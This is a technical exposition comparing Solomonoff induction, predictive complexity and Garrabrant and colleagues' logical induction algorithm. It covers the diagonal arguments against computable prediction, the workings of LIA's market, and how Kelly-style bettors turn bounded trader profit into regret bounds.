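The constant $K(\mu)$ depends on the reference machine. One universal computer can run another's programs after reading a translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the length of that program, but the translation program can be arbitrarily long. A badly chosen machine could raise the complexity of a 100-bit hypothesis to a million bits, which would raise the limit on squared error from 34.7 to 346,574. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

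Defenders can reply that a bad choice of universal machine does only finite damage. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), $M$ succeeds in the long run even with a terrible machine. Hutter concedes that forecasts after a short string can be arbitrary. He recommends putting our existing scientific knowledge before the data, because the choice among reasonable machines matters less when the string is long. Sterkenburg objects that the theory treats all universal machines alike, so someone who prefers a "natural" one needs a separate argument for it. He also points out that for any two versions of $M$ there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. On data from a computable measure, however, both versions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

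Sterkenburg also doubts that a preference for simple hypotheses matters much to the argument. Dominance requires only that every hypothesis get a positive weight, whether or not simple ones get more. Hutter defends the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ on the grounds that no other computable weighting $w'$ can improve the regret bound by more than about $K(w')\ln2$ for any hypothesis, but many other weightings share this property.

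The bounds also don't determine when errors occur. A short program can print zeros up to day $10^{100}$ and ones from then on. The forecasts of $M$ settle near 0 long before the switch, so $M$ makes a large error when it comes, which the cumulative bound allows. Hutter discusses a simpler sequence, with a 1 for every sunrise. The probability that $M$ gives to a 0 on day $n$ is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. This probability is small on most days but jumps on days with short descriptions, such as day $2^{20}$.

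The probabilities of a 0 have a finite sum, which Hutter counts in favour of $M$. After enough sunrises, $M$ gives an unbroken future a probability near 1, whereas Laplace's rule gives it probability zero after any number of sunrises. Yet the jumps in the probability of a 0 never stop, and no computable function bounds how quickly they shrink. Suppose a program could compute, for each $k$, a day $f(k)$ from which the probability of a 0 stays below $2^{-k}$. The program and $k$ together describe $f(k)$ in at most about $2\log_2k$ bits plus a constant, so on day $f(k)$ $M$ gives a 0 a probability of at least some constant times $1/k^2$. For large $k$ this exceeds $2^{-k}$, so the program cannot exist.

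### The diagonal argument

Neither $K$ nor $M$ is computable. Any known program for $\mu$ gives an upper bound on $K(\mu)$, and so an explicit bound on regret, but no algorithm can always tell whether a shorter program exists. The forecasts are harder to approximate than $M$ itself, because each is a ratio of two values of $M$. As a computer improves its lower estimates of both values, the ratio can move in either direction. The estimated ratio converges on the forecast, but we never know how close it is. The limiting prices of a logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues prove to dominate $M$, are also computable only in the limit.

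In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Legg gives a short version of the proof in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Take any program $p$ that guesses the next binary digit from the digits so far. Let each digit of a sequence be the opposite of $p$'s guess. A program can generate this sequence by running $p$ and reversing its guesses, so the sequence is computable, but $p$ guesses every digit wrong.

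If $p$ gives probabilities, the opponent chooses the digit with the lower probability. The logarithmic loss of $p$ is then at least $\ln 2$ a day, while an expert that runs the generating program loses nothing. The regret is at least 693 after 1,000 days and keeps growing.

The program that generates the sequence defeating $p$ is only a few instructions longer than $p$, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg concludes that a computable predictor that eventually learns to predict all sequences of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of roughly $n$ or more.

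Sterkenburg uses a similar argument to show that no program can produce estimates that rise toward the forecasts of $M$ from below. If one could, an opponent could search for a number of 1s after which the estimate for another 1 exceeds 50%, write that many 1s followed by a 0, and start again. The search would always succeed, because $M$ learns any sequence that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet $M$ would give more than 50% to the wrong digit infinitely often, which its error bound rules out.

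The argument works for any class of forecasters in which one member can run another and reverse its answer, which is why the mixture over all polynomial-time forecasters cannot run in polynomial time. A program that generates the whole sequence from scratch must rerun $p$ for all the earlier days, but it still runs in polynomial time. If $p$ takes $n^3$ steps on day $n$, for example, the total is only about $n^4$ steps. The running time of a forecaster with bounded regret against every polynomial-time expert must therefore exceed any given polynomial on infinitely many days. Legg notes that the same reasoning applies to other limits on time or memory, provided that reversing one bit takes little time or memory.

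Sterkenburg concludes from the argument that the search for a universal method of prediction fails. Levin's class contains a member that dominates all the others, but that member's forecasts are not even semicomputable. He asks why we shouldn't average over the computable measures alone if we give up on computing the forecasts. That mixture also learns every computable pattern, and it is a proper measure. Hutter defends the larger class on the grounds that $M$ can at least be approximated from below.

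### Predictive complexity

Vladimir Vovk approached the same question from expert advice. Given a loss function, we can ask for the computable strategy whose total loss is lowest on every sequence, up to a constant. The diagonal argument shows that there isn't one. But as Kalnishkan (2002), in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Predictive Complexity*, explains, an optimum often exists in a slightly larger class, the *superloss processes*. Such a process assigns a number $L(x)$ to every string, and after every string there must be some forecast $p$ with

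$$L(x0)\ge L(x)+\ell(p,0)\quad\text{and}\quad L(x1)\ge L(x)+\ell(p,1).$$

The running total of the allowances in the Aggregating Algorithm is an example, because each day some forecast stays within the allowance whatever the answer is. The total loss of any strategy is another example.

Under logarithmic loss, each superloss process $L$ corresponds to a semimeasure $\nu$ through $L(x)=-\ln\nu(x)$. The two conditions become $\nu(x0)\le(1-p)\,\nu(x)$ and $\nu(x1)\le p\,\nu(x)$, and some $p$ satisfies both exactly when $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)$. The superloss processes that a program can approximate from above therefore correspond to the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. The smallest of these processes, up to a constant, is $-\ln M(x)$.

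Vovk calls the smallest such process for a given loss function its *predictive complexity*. For squared loss, the Aggregating Algorithm's formula produces it. With $L_1,L_2,\dots$ a list of all the superloss processes that a program can approximate from above, and $w_k$ their weights,

$$L(x)=-\tfrac12\ln\sum_k w_k\,e^{-2L_k(x)}\;\le\;L_k(x)+\tfrac12\ln(1/w_k).$$

On every sequence, predictive complexity exceeds the loss of each computable strategy by at most a constant, which is 34.7 for a strategy with weight $2^{-100}$. The forecasts that achieve this loss are generally uncomputable, so predictive complexity is a limit on how well algorithms can predict and usually not the loss of any particular algorithm. Kalnishkan proves that for most strings, predictive complexity is close to the loss of a simple strategy such as always forecasting 50%.

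Vovk and Chris Watkins proved that every *mixable* loss function has a predictive complexity. A loss function is mixable if aggregating predictors adds only a constant to the loss, as with logarithmic and squared loss. *Predictive Complexity and Generalized Entropy Rate of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (2012) states that absolute loss is not mixable. When Kalnishkan wrote, it was an open problem whether any unmixable loss function has a predictive complexity in the full sense.

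### Time-bounded versions and other approximations

We can make the mixture runnable on a computer by limiting the running time of its programs. The mixture of polynomial-time forecasters with a step limit for each program is one such version of Solomonoff induction. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior instead reduces a program's weight the longer it runs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) studies a variant in which doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. If a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ digits of the data in $n^2$ steps, its weight after $n$ days is $2^{-100}/n^2$. The total logarithmic loss is then at most $69.3+2\ln n$, a bound that now grows with time, but slowly, reaching about 97 after a million days.

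Filan and his co-authors prove a loss bound of this kind for data from any distribution that is computable in polynomial time. Their variant of Schmidhuber's prior takes doubly exponential time to compute, and no polynomial-time algorithm computes it, as we would expect from the diagonal argument. Schmidhuber's original prior takes only exponential time, but its known loss bounds cover only data drawn from a similar prior.

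Hutter accepts that practitioners must approximate $M$ crudely and treats $M$ itself as a "gold standard" to aim at. But every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the charge that $M$ is uncomputable by pointing to approximations, and the charge that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary by pointing out that different versions of $M$ converge. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that they can't rely on both answers together, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same forecasts, even on data from a computable measure.

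Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the damage that a small approximation error can do. They are motivated by work that trains neural networks to imitate universal prediction on the output of programs with limited length and running time. Suppose that on data drawn from the universal mixture, a forecaster's expected total logarithmic loss exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits. Her total squared error on data from a particular $\mu$ is still finite, but the bound on it includes a term proportional to $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits and $\eta$ is a millionth of a bit, that term is of order $10^{24}$.

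Li and Teng show that errors of this size do occur for infinitely many hypotheses. They take a computable sequence with an initial string $y$ to which the mixture gives a tiny probability $q$, and replace the next $N$ forecasts along the sequence with 50%. This adds at most $qN$ bits of loss on average, because data from the mixture begin with $y$ only with probability $q$. But all $N$ bad forecasts occur on the chosen sequence. The extra squared error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over hypotheses in proportion to their weights.

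## The case for denying efficient bettors unlimited profit

Solomonoff induction predicts a string of digits one at a time. A forecaster of mathematical claims must also account for the logical connections between them. If one sentence is the negation of another, exactly one of them is true, and she can know this long before she knows which. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a computable forecaster that would learn both these connections and patterns in the answers. They call the result a "Solomonoff-style approach" to logical uncertainty. It combines Solomonoff's method with the idea, formalized by Haim Gaifman in 1964, of giving coherent probabilities to all the sentences of a logical language.

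"Logical Induction" illustrates how little LIA starts with, using an example in which the basic sentences of arithmetic are numbered and the algorithm is connected to a theorem prover. LIA receives only messages such as "92305 or 19666 is true" and "8517 is false", much as Solomonoff's predictor receives only zeros and ones. From these messages it develops beliefs about all arithmetical claims. With a prover for set theory, the same algorithm would develop beliefs about sets. If the basic sentences described the pixels of a webcam image, it would learn to predict the picture.

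Logical inductors, meaning forecasters that satisfy the criterion, are "not intended for practical use". Garrabrant and colleagues therefore compare LIA with Solomonoff induction rather than with belief propagation, an efficient method for calculating probabilities in a network of related variables. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but it has been useful as a recipe for other methods. It consults many experts, rewards accurate predictions and penalizes complexity. Ensemble methods in machine learning do this with a manageable number of experts and often predict well. LIA might provide a similar recipe for logical claims. One could take a limited domain and a collection of very fast traders, then use standard approximation methods to look for nearly stable prices. In 2016 nobody had tested whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

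The main argument for the criterion is that many other desirable properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted in a reasoner about mathematics. They designed LIA to guarantee only two of them, that it is computable and that no efficient bookie can exploit it. Ten others follow, including coherent probabilities in the limit and a qualified trust in its own future beliefs. They see a parallel with probability theory, where many good properties also follow from the single requirement of avoiding Dutch books.

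LIA lacks at least three of the remaining five properties. It is inefficient, and nobody can direct it towards a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also fails Gaifman's requirement that confidence in a general claim approach certainty as the reasoner checks more of its instances. No computable method can meet that requirement and also be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also admit "ample room to disagree" about how well LIA achieves some of the other properties, because those properties hold only in the limit or with errors that vanish slowly.

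### Missed patterns as opportunities for profit

A mixture forecaster learns a pattern by giving more influence to the experts who predict it, while a logical inductor learns it because a trader could otherwise profit from it without limit. Suppose an efficient method detects a pattern in mathematics, and the market's prices keep missing it by some fixed margin. If a trader can use the method to win repeatedly while limiting his risk, he exploits the market. The logical induction criterion forbids this, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern. In this sense, a logical inductor combines the knowledge of all efficient forecasters, represented as traders.

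For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence that the program's output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. Each $\phi_n$ is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program on $n$, but that proof may be enormously long.

Suppose the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process has published the sentence, and then repeat. He never risks more than 90 cents at a time and makes at least 10 cents on each purchase, so he exploits the market. A logical inductor's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ must therefore be at least 90 cents from some day on, and the same argument works for any other price below a dollar.

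The price reaches that value while the program is still running on input $n$, however long the run takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Sometimes a trader can profit without knowing anything about mathematics. If the price of Goldbach's conjecture fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. He would make at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40. The price of any fixed sentence must therefore converge.

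A trader who bought 10 shares at the first low, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third would also profit from every cycle. But his worst possible loss would grow with each purchase, because each would cost more than all his earlier profits. Since that loss has no limit, he would not count as exploiting the market.

### Keep the experts small

Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict every digit of the sequence, whereas a trader can bet on two sentences and ignore everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues call this design principle "keep the experts small".

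Their main example is a trader who compares the price $p$ of a sentence $\phi$ with the price $p'$ of its negation. Let $g=1-p-p'$ be the amount by which the two prices fall short of a dollar. One way to program him is to have him buy $g$ shares in each sentence, or sell shares in each if $g$ is negative. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares together are worth $g$ dollars. They cost $g(p+p')=g(1-g)$ dollars. His profit is

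$$g-g(1-g)=g^2.$$

At prices of 50 and 45 cents, he buys a twentieth of a share in each sentence. He pays 4.75 cents for shares that are together worth 5 cents, without any opinion about $\phi$ and without waiting for settlement. If the prices never changed, he would make a quarter of a cent every day and exploit the market.

Because this trader never loses, the criterion implies that his total profit, the sum of $g^2$ over all days, stays below some finite limit. The gap $g$ must therefore shrink to zero. He can also trade a new sentence each day, as long as some efficient program lists the sentences. After enough days, the prices of each day's sentence and its negation must then always add up to nearly a dollar, even if the deductive process never settles any of the sentences.

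According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the logical induction paper had a special rule for this kind of trade. Anyone who owned equal amounts of a sentence and its negation could exchange them with the market maker for cash. If shares in the two were priced at 50 and 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of a share in each for 19 cents and exchange them for 20. The published version doesn't need this rule because traders can bet on sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", and every plausible world is consistent with the meaning of these words.

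In slides for a talk on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues say they were surprised to find that a reasoner can avoid exploitation without built-in rules for coherent beliefs. A good enough procedure for balancing bets "can and must learn" to imitate the deductive rules that settle them.

### MarketMaker: finding the prices

LIA has three parts. Each day, *TradingFirm* combines the orders of many traders into a single strategy, using *Budgeter* to limit what each trader can lose. *MarketMaker* then searches for prices at which the combined strategy gains almost nothing in any world.

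Consider first a single trader and a single sentence. If $T(p)$ is the number of shares he orders at price $p$, with sales counted as negative, Garrabrant and colleagues define the map

$$\operatorname{fix}(p)=\max\big(0,\min(1,\;p+T(p))\big).$$

The map raises the price when the bettor wants to buy and lowers it when he wants to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. At a *fixed point*, the map leaves the price unchanged. This happens if he orders nothing, wants to buy when the price is already $1, or wants to sell when it is already $0. He cannot profit in any of these cases.

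Suppose the trader orders $T(p)=1-2p^2$ shares at price $p$. He buys half a share at 50 cents and sells 0.62 shares at 90 cents. The fixed point is $p=1/\sqrt2$, about 70.7 cents, where he orders nothing. A more eager trader who orders $2-p$ shares buys at every price, so his fixed point is a dollar. There he buys one share for a dollar, and it can never be worth more than he paid.

With several sentences, the map adjusts each price by the order for that sentence, and each order may depend on all the prices. Three prices correspond to a point in a cube, and $m$ prices to a point in an $m$-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that a continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, so the theorem applies to this map. If $T(\phi)$ is the order for $\phi$ at the fixed point and $V(\phi)$ is the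 price, the day's deal is worth

$$\sum_\phi T(\phi)\,\big(\mathbb{W}(\phi)-V(\phi)\big)\;\le\;0$$

in every world $\mathbb{W}$. No term is positive, because the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0.

The theorem does not provide a way to find the fixed point. In the example, if we start at 50 cents and keep applying the map, the price alternates between a dollar and zero forever. LIA's prices must also be fractions, and $1/\sqrt2$ isn't one. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractions one after another, and on day $n$ it accepts the first list at which the deal is worth at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world.

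At 70 cents, the trader in the example buys 0.02 shares, gaining 0.6 cents if the sentence is true and losing 1.4 cents if it is false. That gain is within the limit on day 7, which is 0.78 cents, but exceeds the limit on day 8, which is 0.39 cents. A price of 70.7 cents would keep the gain within the limit until day 13.

The search always ends, because every list of prices close enough to a fixed point passes the test. But it can take a very long time. If the strategy involves twenty sentences, there are more than $10^{40}$ ways to price them in whole cents, and each test may have to cover about a million combinations of true and false.

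The daily limits $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18,\dots$ add up to 1, so a trader who faces MarketMaker alone can never be more than a dollar ahead in any world.

### Budgeter and TradingFirm

MarketMaker can handle many traders at once by treating their combined orders as the orders of one trader. But if one trader wins a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined profit is zero, so MarketMaker's limit on combined profit would not stop the first from exploiting the market. Budgeter solves this problem by limiting each trader's losses to a budget of $b$ dollars.

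Suppose a trader has a budget of $b=2$ dollars and wants to buy three shares a day for two days, at 50 cents a share, in a sentence that has not yet been proved or disproved. The first purchase puts 1.50 dollars at risk, which the budget allows. The second would risk another 1.50 dollars, but only 0.50 dollars of the budget remains, so Budgeter scales the order down to a third, or one share.

In general, let $m(\mathbb{W})$ be his budget plus his worth so far in world $\mathbb{W}$, and $\ell(\mathbb{W})$ the amount that today's orders would lose there. Budgeter multiplies the orders by

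$$\min_{\mathbb{W}}\;\frac{1}{\max\big(1,\;\ell(\mathbb{W})/m(\mathbb{W})\big)},$$

where $\mathbb{W}$ runs over the worlds plausible that day.

Budgeter also records what the trader would have lost with his original orders. After the second day, this comes to 3 dollars in worlds where the sentence is false. Since this exceeds his budget, he cannot trade again, even if the process later proves the sentence and his four shares pay out. A budget of 4 dollars would not have affected his first two days. Every exploiting trader has limited risk, so for each one some budget is large enough that Budgeter never interferes.

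TradingFirm lists all polynomial-time traders by running programs with step limits, and a mixture can list polynomial-time forecasters the same way. A program that doesn't output a valid strategy within its limit makes no trades that day. Trader $k$ starts trading on day $k$.

Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader needs, TradingFirm uses a copy of him with every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets weight $2^{-(k+b)}$. If $B^{b,k}_n$ is what this copy orders on day $n$, the firm's order is

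$$F_n=\sum_{k\le n}\;\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-(k+b)}\,B^{b,k}_n.$$

The algorithm can calculate the second sum even though it has infinitely many terms. By day $n$ each trader has made only finitely many trades, so there is a limit to how much it could have lost. All copies of the trader with budgets above that limit place identical orders, so the firm can add their weights together.

A copy with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars. The firm's total loss is therefore at most

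$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-(k+b)}\,b=2$$

dollars. Suppose now that some polynomial-time trader exploits LIA's prices. He is number $k$ on the list for some $k$. Joining on day $k$ instead of day 1 changes his worth by only a finite amount, so he still exploits the market, and some budget $b$ is large enough not to interfere with him. That copy's winnings grow without limit. The firm receives a fixed fraction of them, $2^{-(k+b)}$, and loses at most 2 dollars on everybody else, so its winnings also grow without limit. But MarketMaker never lets the firm get more than a dollar ahead. This contradiction proves that no polynomial-time trader exploits LIA, and the same reasoning implies a cap on each trader's profit.

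### How LIA differs from a mixture

LIA's starting weights work like those of a mixture over an infinite list of experts. Since $2^{-b}$ adds up to 1 over all budgets, the copies of trader $k$ have a total weight of $2^{-k}$. The price can even be a weighted average of opinions. Suppose a trader who believes that a sentence has probability $q$ orders $q-p$ shares at price $p$. If the firm consists of such traders, with opinions $q_i$ and weights $w_i$, its combined order is zero when

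$$\sum_i w_i(q_i-p)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\sum_i w_iq_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This is the formula for a mixture's forecast. If one trader has weight $\tfrac12$ and an opinion of 80%, and the other has weight $\tfrac14$ and an opinion of 20%, the price is 60 cents.

LIA differs in having no step that reweights traders by their past success after the answers arrive, so a trader's influence changes only through its own orders and budget.

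Suppose these two traders bet on a new sentence every day, always with the same opinions, and each sentence turns out false the next day. A mixture would begin to favour the second expert after the first answer. In LIA the price stays at 60 cents for eight days while the first trader loses 12 cents a day. Then his copy with a 1-dollar budget runs out, which halves his weight, and the price falls to 50 cents. As further copies run out, the price falls to 40 cents, then 32, and so on towards 20.

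The sum over budgets therefore acts partly like multiplicative weights. If $L$ is the largest loss that a trader's original orders have shown in any plausible world so far, all his copies with budgets up to $L$ have stopped trading. The remaining copies have a total weight of $2^{-k-\lfloor L\rfloor}$, where $\lfloor L\rfloor$ is $L$ rounded down, so his weight halves with every whole dollar of loss.

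But $L$ can be large even for a trader who is right. If he buys one share in each of a hundred unrelated sentences at 50 cents before any of them settles, he is down 50 dollars in the worst plausible world. His weight falls by a factor of $2^{50}$ and never recovers, even if all the sentences turn out true.

Winnings do not increase a trader's weight either. They increase the amount Budgeter lets it risk, but the trader benefits only if it is programmed to place larger orders after a success. In a mixture, the best expert's share of the total weight grows automatically. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way LIA updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave open whether a more principled account exists.

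The differences between the three standards also show in what each guarantee limits and what its constants are:

| | Expert advice | Solomonoff induction | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | The experts on a chosen list, finite or infinite | All computable measures | All polynomial-time traders |
| Bounded quantity | Regret against each expert, at every horizon | Regret in logarithmic loss against each measure, at every horizon | The worth of each trader with limited risk, over all days and plausible worlds |
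| Constants | Explicit, such as $\ln(1/w_i)$ for logarithmic loss | $K(\mu)\ln2$; $K(\mu)$ is uncomputable, but any known program for $\mu$ gives an upper bound | Some finite limit for each trader, which the criterion does not specify |
| Computability | Computable if the list of experts is | Uncomputable; a program can approximate $M$ from below | Computable, by LIA, but far too slow to use |

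## Whether bounded profit amounts to bounded regret

A regret bound limits how far a forecaster's loss can exceed an expert's, while the logical induction criterion limits how much money a trader can win. A limit on winnings does not obviously imply a limit on regret. But in a market where everybody follows a betting rule that John Kelly published in 1956, a forecaster cannot fall far behind an expert without giving someone a way to profit.

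### Markets of Kelly bettors

Suppose a bettor thinks that a claim has probability $q$, and a share in it costs $p < q$. Staking all his money would maximize his expected profit today, but if he did this every day, his first loss would ruin him. If he always staked the same small sum, he would probably avoid ruin, but his winnings would never compound. Under Kelly's rule, he maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth by staking a fraction $(q-p)/(1-p)$ of his wealth on yes or, when $q < p$, a fraction $(p-q)/p$ on no.

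Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market in which all bettors do this and an auctioneer sets the price so that their orders match. Let two bettors own 50 cents each and believe in a yes with probabilities of 80% and 40%. At a price of 60 cents, the first stakes half his money, 25 cents, which buys 0.417 shares in a yes. The second stakes a third of his, 16.7 cents, on a no at 40 cents a share, which also buys 0.417 shares. The orders match, so 60 cents is the market price. In general, if bettor $i$ owns a fraction $w_i$ of all the money and has belief $q_i$, the price is

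$$p=\sum_i w_iq_i.$$

After a yes, the first bettor has 66.7 cents and the second 33.3 cents. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. If each bettor starts with a probability of 1/2 of being the one to trust, a yes changes these probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. If neither changes his mind, the next price is 66.7 cents. A yes always multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by $q/p$, and a no multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The market is therefore the mixture forecaster for logarithmic loss, with wealth as the weights.

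Multiplying these factors over $T$ days gives bettor $i$ a wealth of

$$w_i\,e^{R_T},$$

where $R_T$ is the market's regret against him in logarithmic loss. He can't own more than all the money, so $R_T\le\ln(1/w_i)$. This is the usual bound for a mixture, and the proof shows what regret means in money. It is the logarithm of the factor by which an expert would have multiplied his wealth by betting against the forecaster.

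Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors wagering on tosses of a fair coin. Each bettor had a fixed, randomly chosen belief about the probability of heads, yet the market price closely followed the observed frequency of heads. In one run, after 10 heads in 15 tosses, the richest bettors were those whose beliefs were near two thirds.

In practice many gamblers stake only a fraction $\lambda$ of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a bettor acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is $\lambda q+(1-\lambda)p$, a weighted average of his own belief $q$ and the price $p$. Because the logarithm is concave, his wealth is at least $w_ie^{\lambda R_T}$. The regret bound therefore becomes $\ln(1/w_i)/\lambda$, which is five times the full Kelly bound when $\lambda=0.2$. In the simulation with that value, the price stayed volatile and behaved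 roughly as if each toss counted 4% less than the one after it.

The proof of the regret bound needs only a limit on one bettor's wealth. The other bettors can follow any strategy, and the price can come from any procedure. If a Kelly bettor starts with one dollar and can never own more than $C$ dollars, the regret against him is at most $\ln C$. Since the logical induction criterion limits every efficient trader's winnings, we might hope to apply this argument directly.

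Logarithmic loss is an obstacle to deriving bounded regret from bounded profit. A Kelly bettor who has one dollar and assigns a claim 50% probability orders about 500 shares when the price is a tenth of a cent, and his order grows without limit as the price approaches zero. A trader in logical induction cannot place such orders, because his orders must be continuous at every price from 0 to 1 inclusive.

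LIA's prices can also be exactly zero. On any given day, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero, and a sentence that no active trader bets on has a price of zero. If such a sentence is the day's claim and turns out true, the forecaster's logarithmic loss is infinite, even though no trader has won anything. Bounded profit therefore doesn't bound regret in logarithmic loss. Under squared loss, a single day can add at most 1, and the argument from bounded profit to bounded regret works.

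### Turning a forecaster into a trader

Let an expert forecast $q$ on a day when the price is $p$, and write $d=q-p$ for the difference. If the answer is $y$, the day's regret in squared loss is

$$(p-y)^2-(q-y)^2=2d(y-p)-d^2.$$

A trader who buys $d$ shares, or sells when $d$ is negative, gains $d(y-p)$. If the price is 60 cents and the expert's forecast is 90%, the trader buys 0.3 shares. If the outcome is yes, he gains 12 cents, and the day's regret is $0.24-0.09=0.15$.

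If he bought $d$ shares every day, he could lose any amount over a long run of bad forecasts by the expert. He can limit his risk by starting with one dollar and buying $\tfrac12Kd$ shares each day, where $K$ is his current wealth. Each day then multiplies his wealth by $1+x$, with $x=\tfrac12d(y-p)$. Since both $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, he never loses more than an eighth of his wealth in a day, so he never loses the whole dollar he started with.

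For every $x\ge-\tfrac12$, it is true that $\ln(1+x)\ge x-x^2$. Because $(y-p)^2$ is at most 1, this gives

$$\ln(1+x)\;\ge\;\tfrac12d(y-p)-\tfrac14d^2\;=\;\tfrac14\big[2d(y-p)-d^2\big].$$

The bracket is the day's regret. Adding up the days shows that the logarithm of his wealth is at least a quarter of the total regret. If his wealth never exceeds $C$ dollars, then at every horizon

$$R_T\;\le\;4\ln C.$$

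*Logical Induction* doesn't state this bound, but its criterion implies that a finite $C$ exists under three conditions. The expert must compute his forecasts in polynomial time, and each claim must settle before trading opens the next day. The trader must also be able to compute in polynomial time how earlier claims settled, because his orders depend on his wealth. The trader then runs in polynomial time and risks less than a dollar. If the regret against the expert grew without limit, so would the trader's wealth, and he would exploit the market, which the criterion rules out. Under these conditions, a logical inductor therefore has bounded regret in squared loss against every efficient forecaster, although the criterion doesn't give the value of $C$.

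For mathematical claims, the third condition is stronger than it looks. The traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper see the prices but not the list of published theorems, so they have to compute past answers. If a program can compute yesterday's answer in polynomial time, it can also compute today's, so one of the efficient experts is always right. The regret against that expert equals the forecaster's entire squared loss.

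Suppose the deductive process publishes one digit of pi a day, and each day's claim is that the next digit is a 7. The digits are easy to compute at that pace, so a logical inductor's squared errors on these claims have a finite sum. This is a strong result, but it makes comparison with less accurate experts redundant, because the inductor's regret against them can't exceed that sum.

The comparison is more informative when the answers come from outside mathematics, like the weather, and the traders can read past answers. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts logical induction to this setting. Its "gamblers" see all the observations so far and all the forecasts, and the forecaster is a market in which the gamblers together never make a net profit. LIA's construction also works with traders who can read past answers, since it needs only a list of programs and a step limit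 for each. The explicit constants below apply to such traders too.

### Earlier versions in online learning

The step from regret to profit is older than logical induction. A result in Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010), in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, leads to a much better constant than 4. They consider an imaginary bettor whose capital is $e^{2R_T}$, where $R_T$ is again the regret in squared loss. They prove that if today's answer were a yes with probability $p$, his capital would not rise on average, whatever the expert's forecast:

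$$p\,e^{2[(1-p)^2-(1-q)^2]}+(1-p)\,e^{2[p^2-q^2]}\;\le\;1.$$

Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale. The inequality means a real bettor can do at least as well by trading at price $p$. For each dollar he owns, he buys a number of shares equal to the first exponential minus the second.

If the price is 60 cents and the expert's probability is 90%, the exponentials are 1.35 and 0.41, and their weighted sum is 0.97. The bettor buys 0.94 shares per dollar of his wealth, compared with 0.15 for the trader who stakes half his wealth times $d$. He gains 38% of his wealth if the answer is yes and loses 57% if it is no. The imaginary bettor would gain 35% or lose 59%, so the real bettor does better either way.

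His wealth is always at least $e^{2R_T}$, so if it never exceeds $C$, the regret is at most $\tfrac12\ln C$, an eighth of the earlier bound. Garrabrant and colleagues allow traders to combine prices only by simple arithmetic operations and maxima, which rules out exact exponentials. But a trader can approximate the exponentials by polynomials, more closely each day, which keeps the total effect on the bound as small as we like.

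Chernov and colleagues use these bettors to construct a forecaster, by a method called defensive forecasting. The forecaster gives the bettor for expert $i$ a starting capital of $w_i$, and each day she looks for a forecast that keeps the bettors' total capital from growing, whatever the answer. For yes/no claims, she can always find one, by a continuity argument. If she forecasts 0%, the supermartingale property ensures that the total can't grow after a no. If she forecasts 100%, it can't grow after a yes. If neither forecast is safe against both answers, then some forecast in between makes the total the same after a yes as after a no. Since the total can't rise on average, it can't rise after either answer at that forecast.

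The total capital starts at 1 and never grows, so no bettor's capital can exceed 1. For every expert, therefore,

$$w_i\,e^{2R_T}\le1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_T\le\tfrac12\ln(1/w_i).$$

The Aggregating Algorithm gives exactly this guarantee. Chernov and colleagues point out that the forecasts agree as well, although the methods look different. In the earlier example with experts at 0% and 50%, both methods allow any forecast from 29.6% to 33.1%. A forecaster who prevents a suitable set of bettors from getting rich is, in this case, doing the same thing as one who averages the experts' forecasts, weighted by past success.

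Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, use gamblers in a similar way for losses such as absolute loss, under which regret may have to grow with time. Their basic gambler bets on a coin whose tosses an opponent may control. On toss $t$, he stakes a fraction $(H - T)/t$ of his wealth, where $H$ and $T$ are the numbers of heads and tails so far. After seven heads and two tails, he stakes $(7 - 2)/10$, or half, of his wealth on heads.

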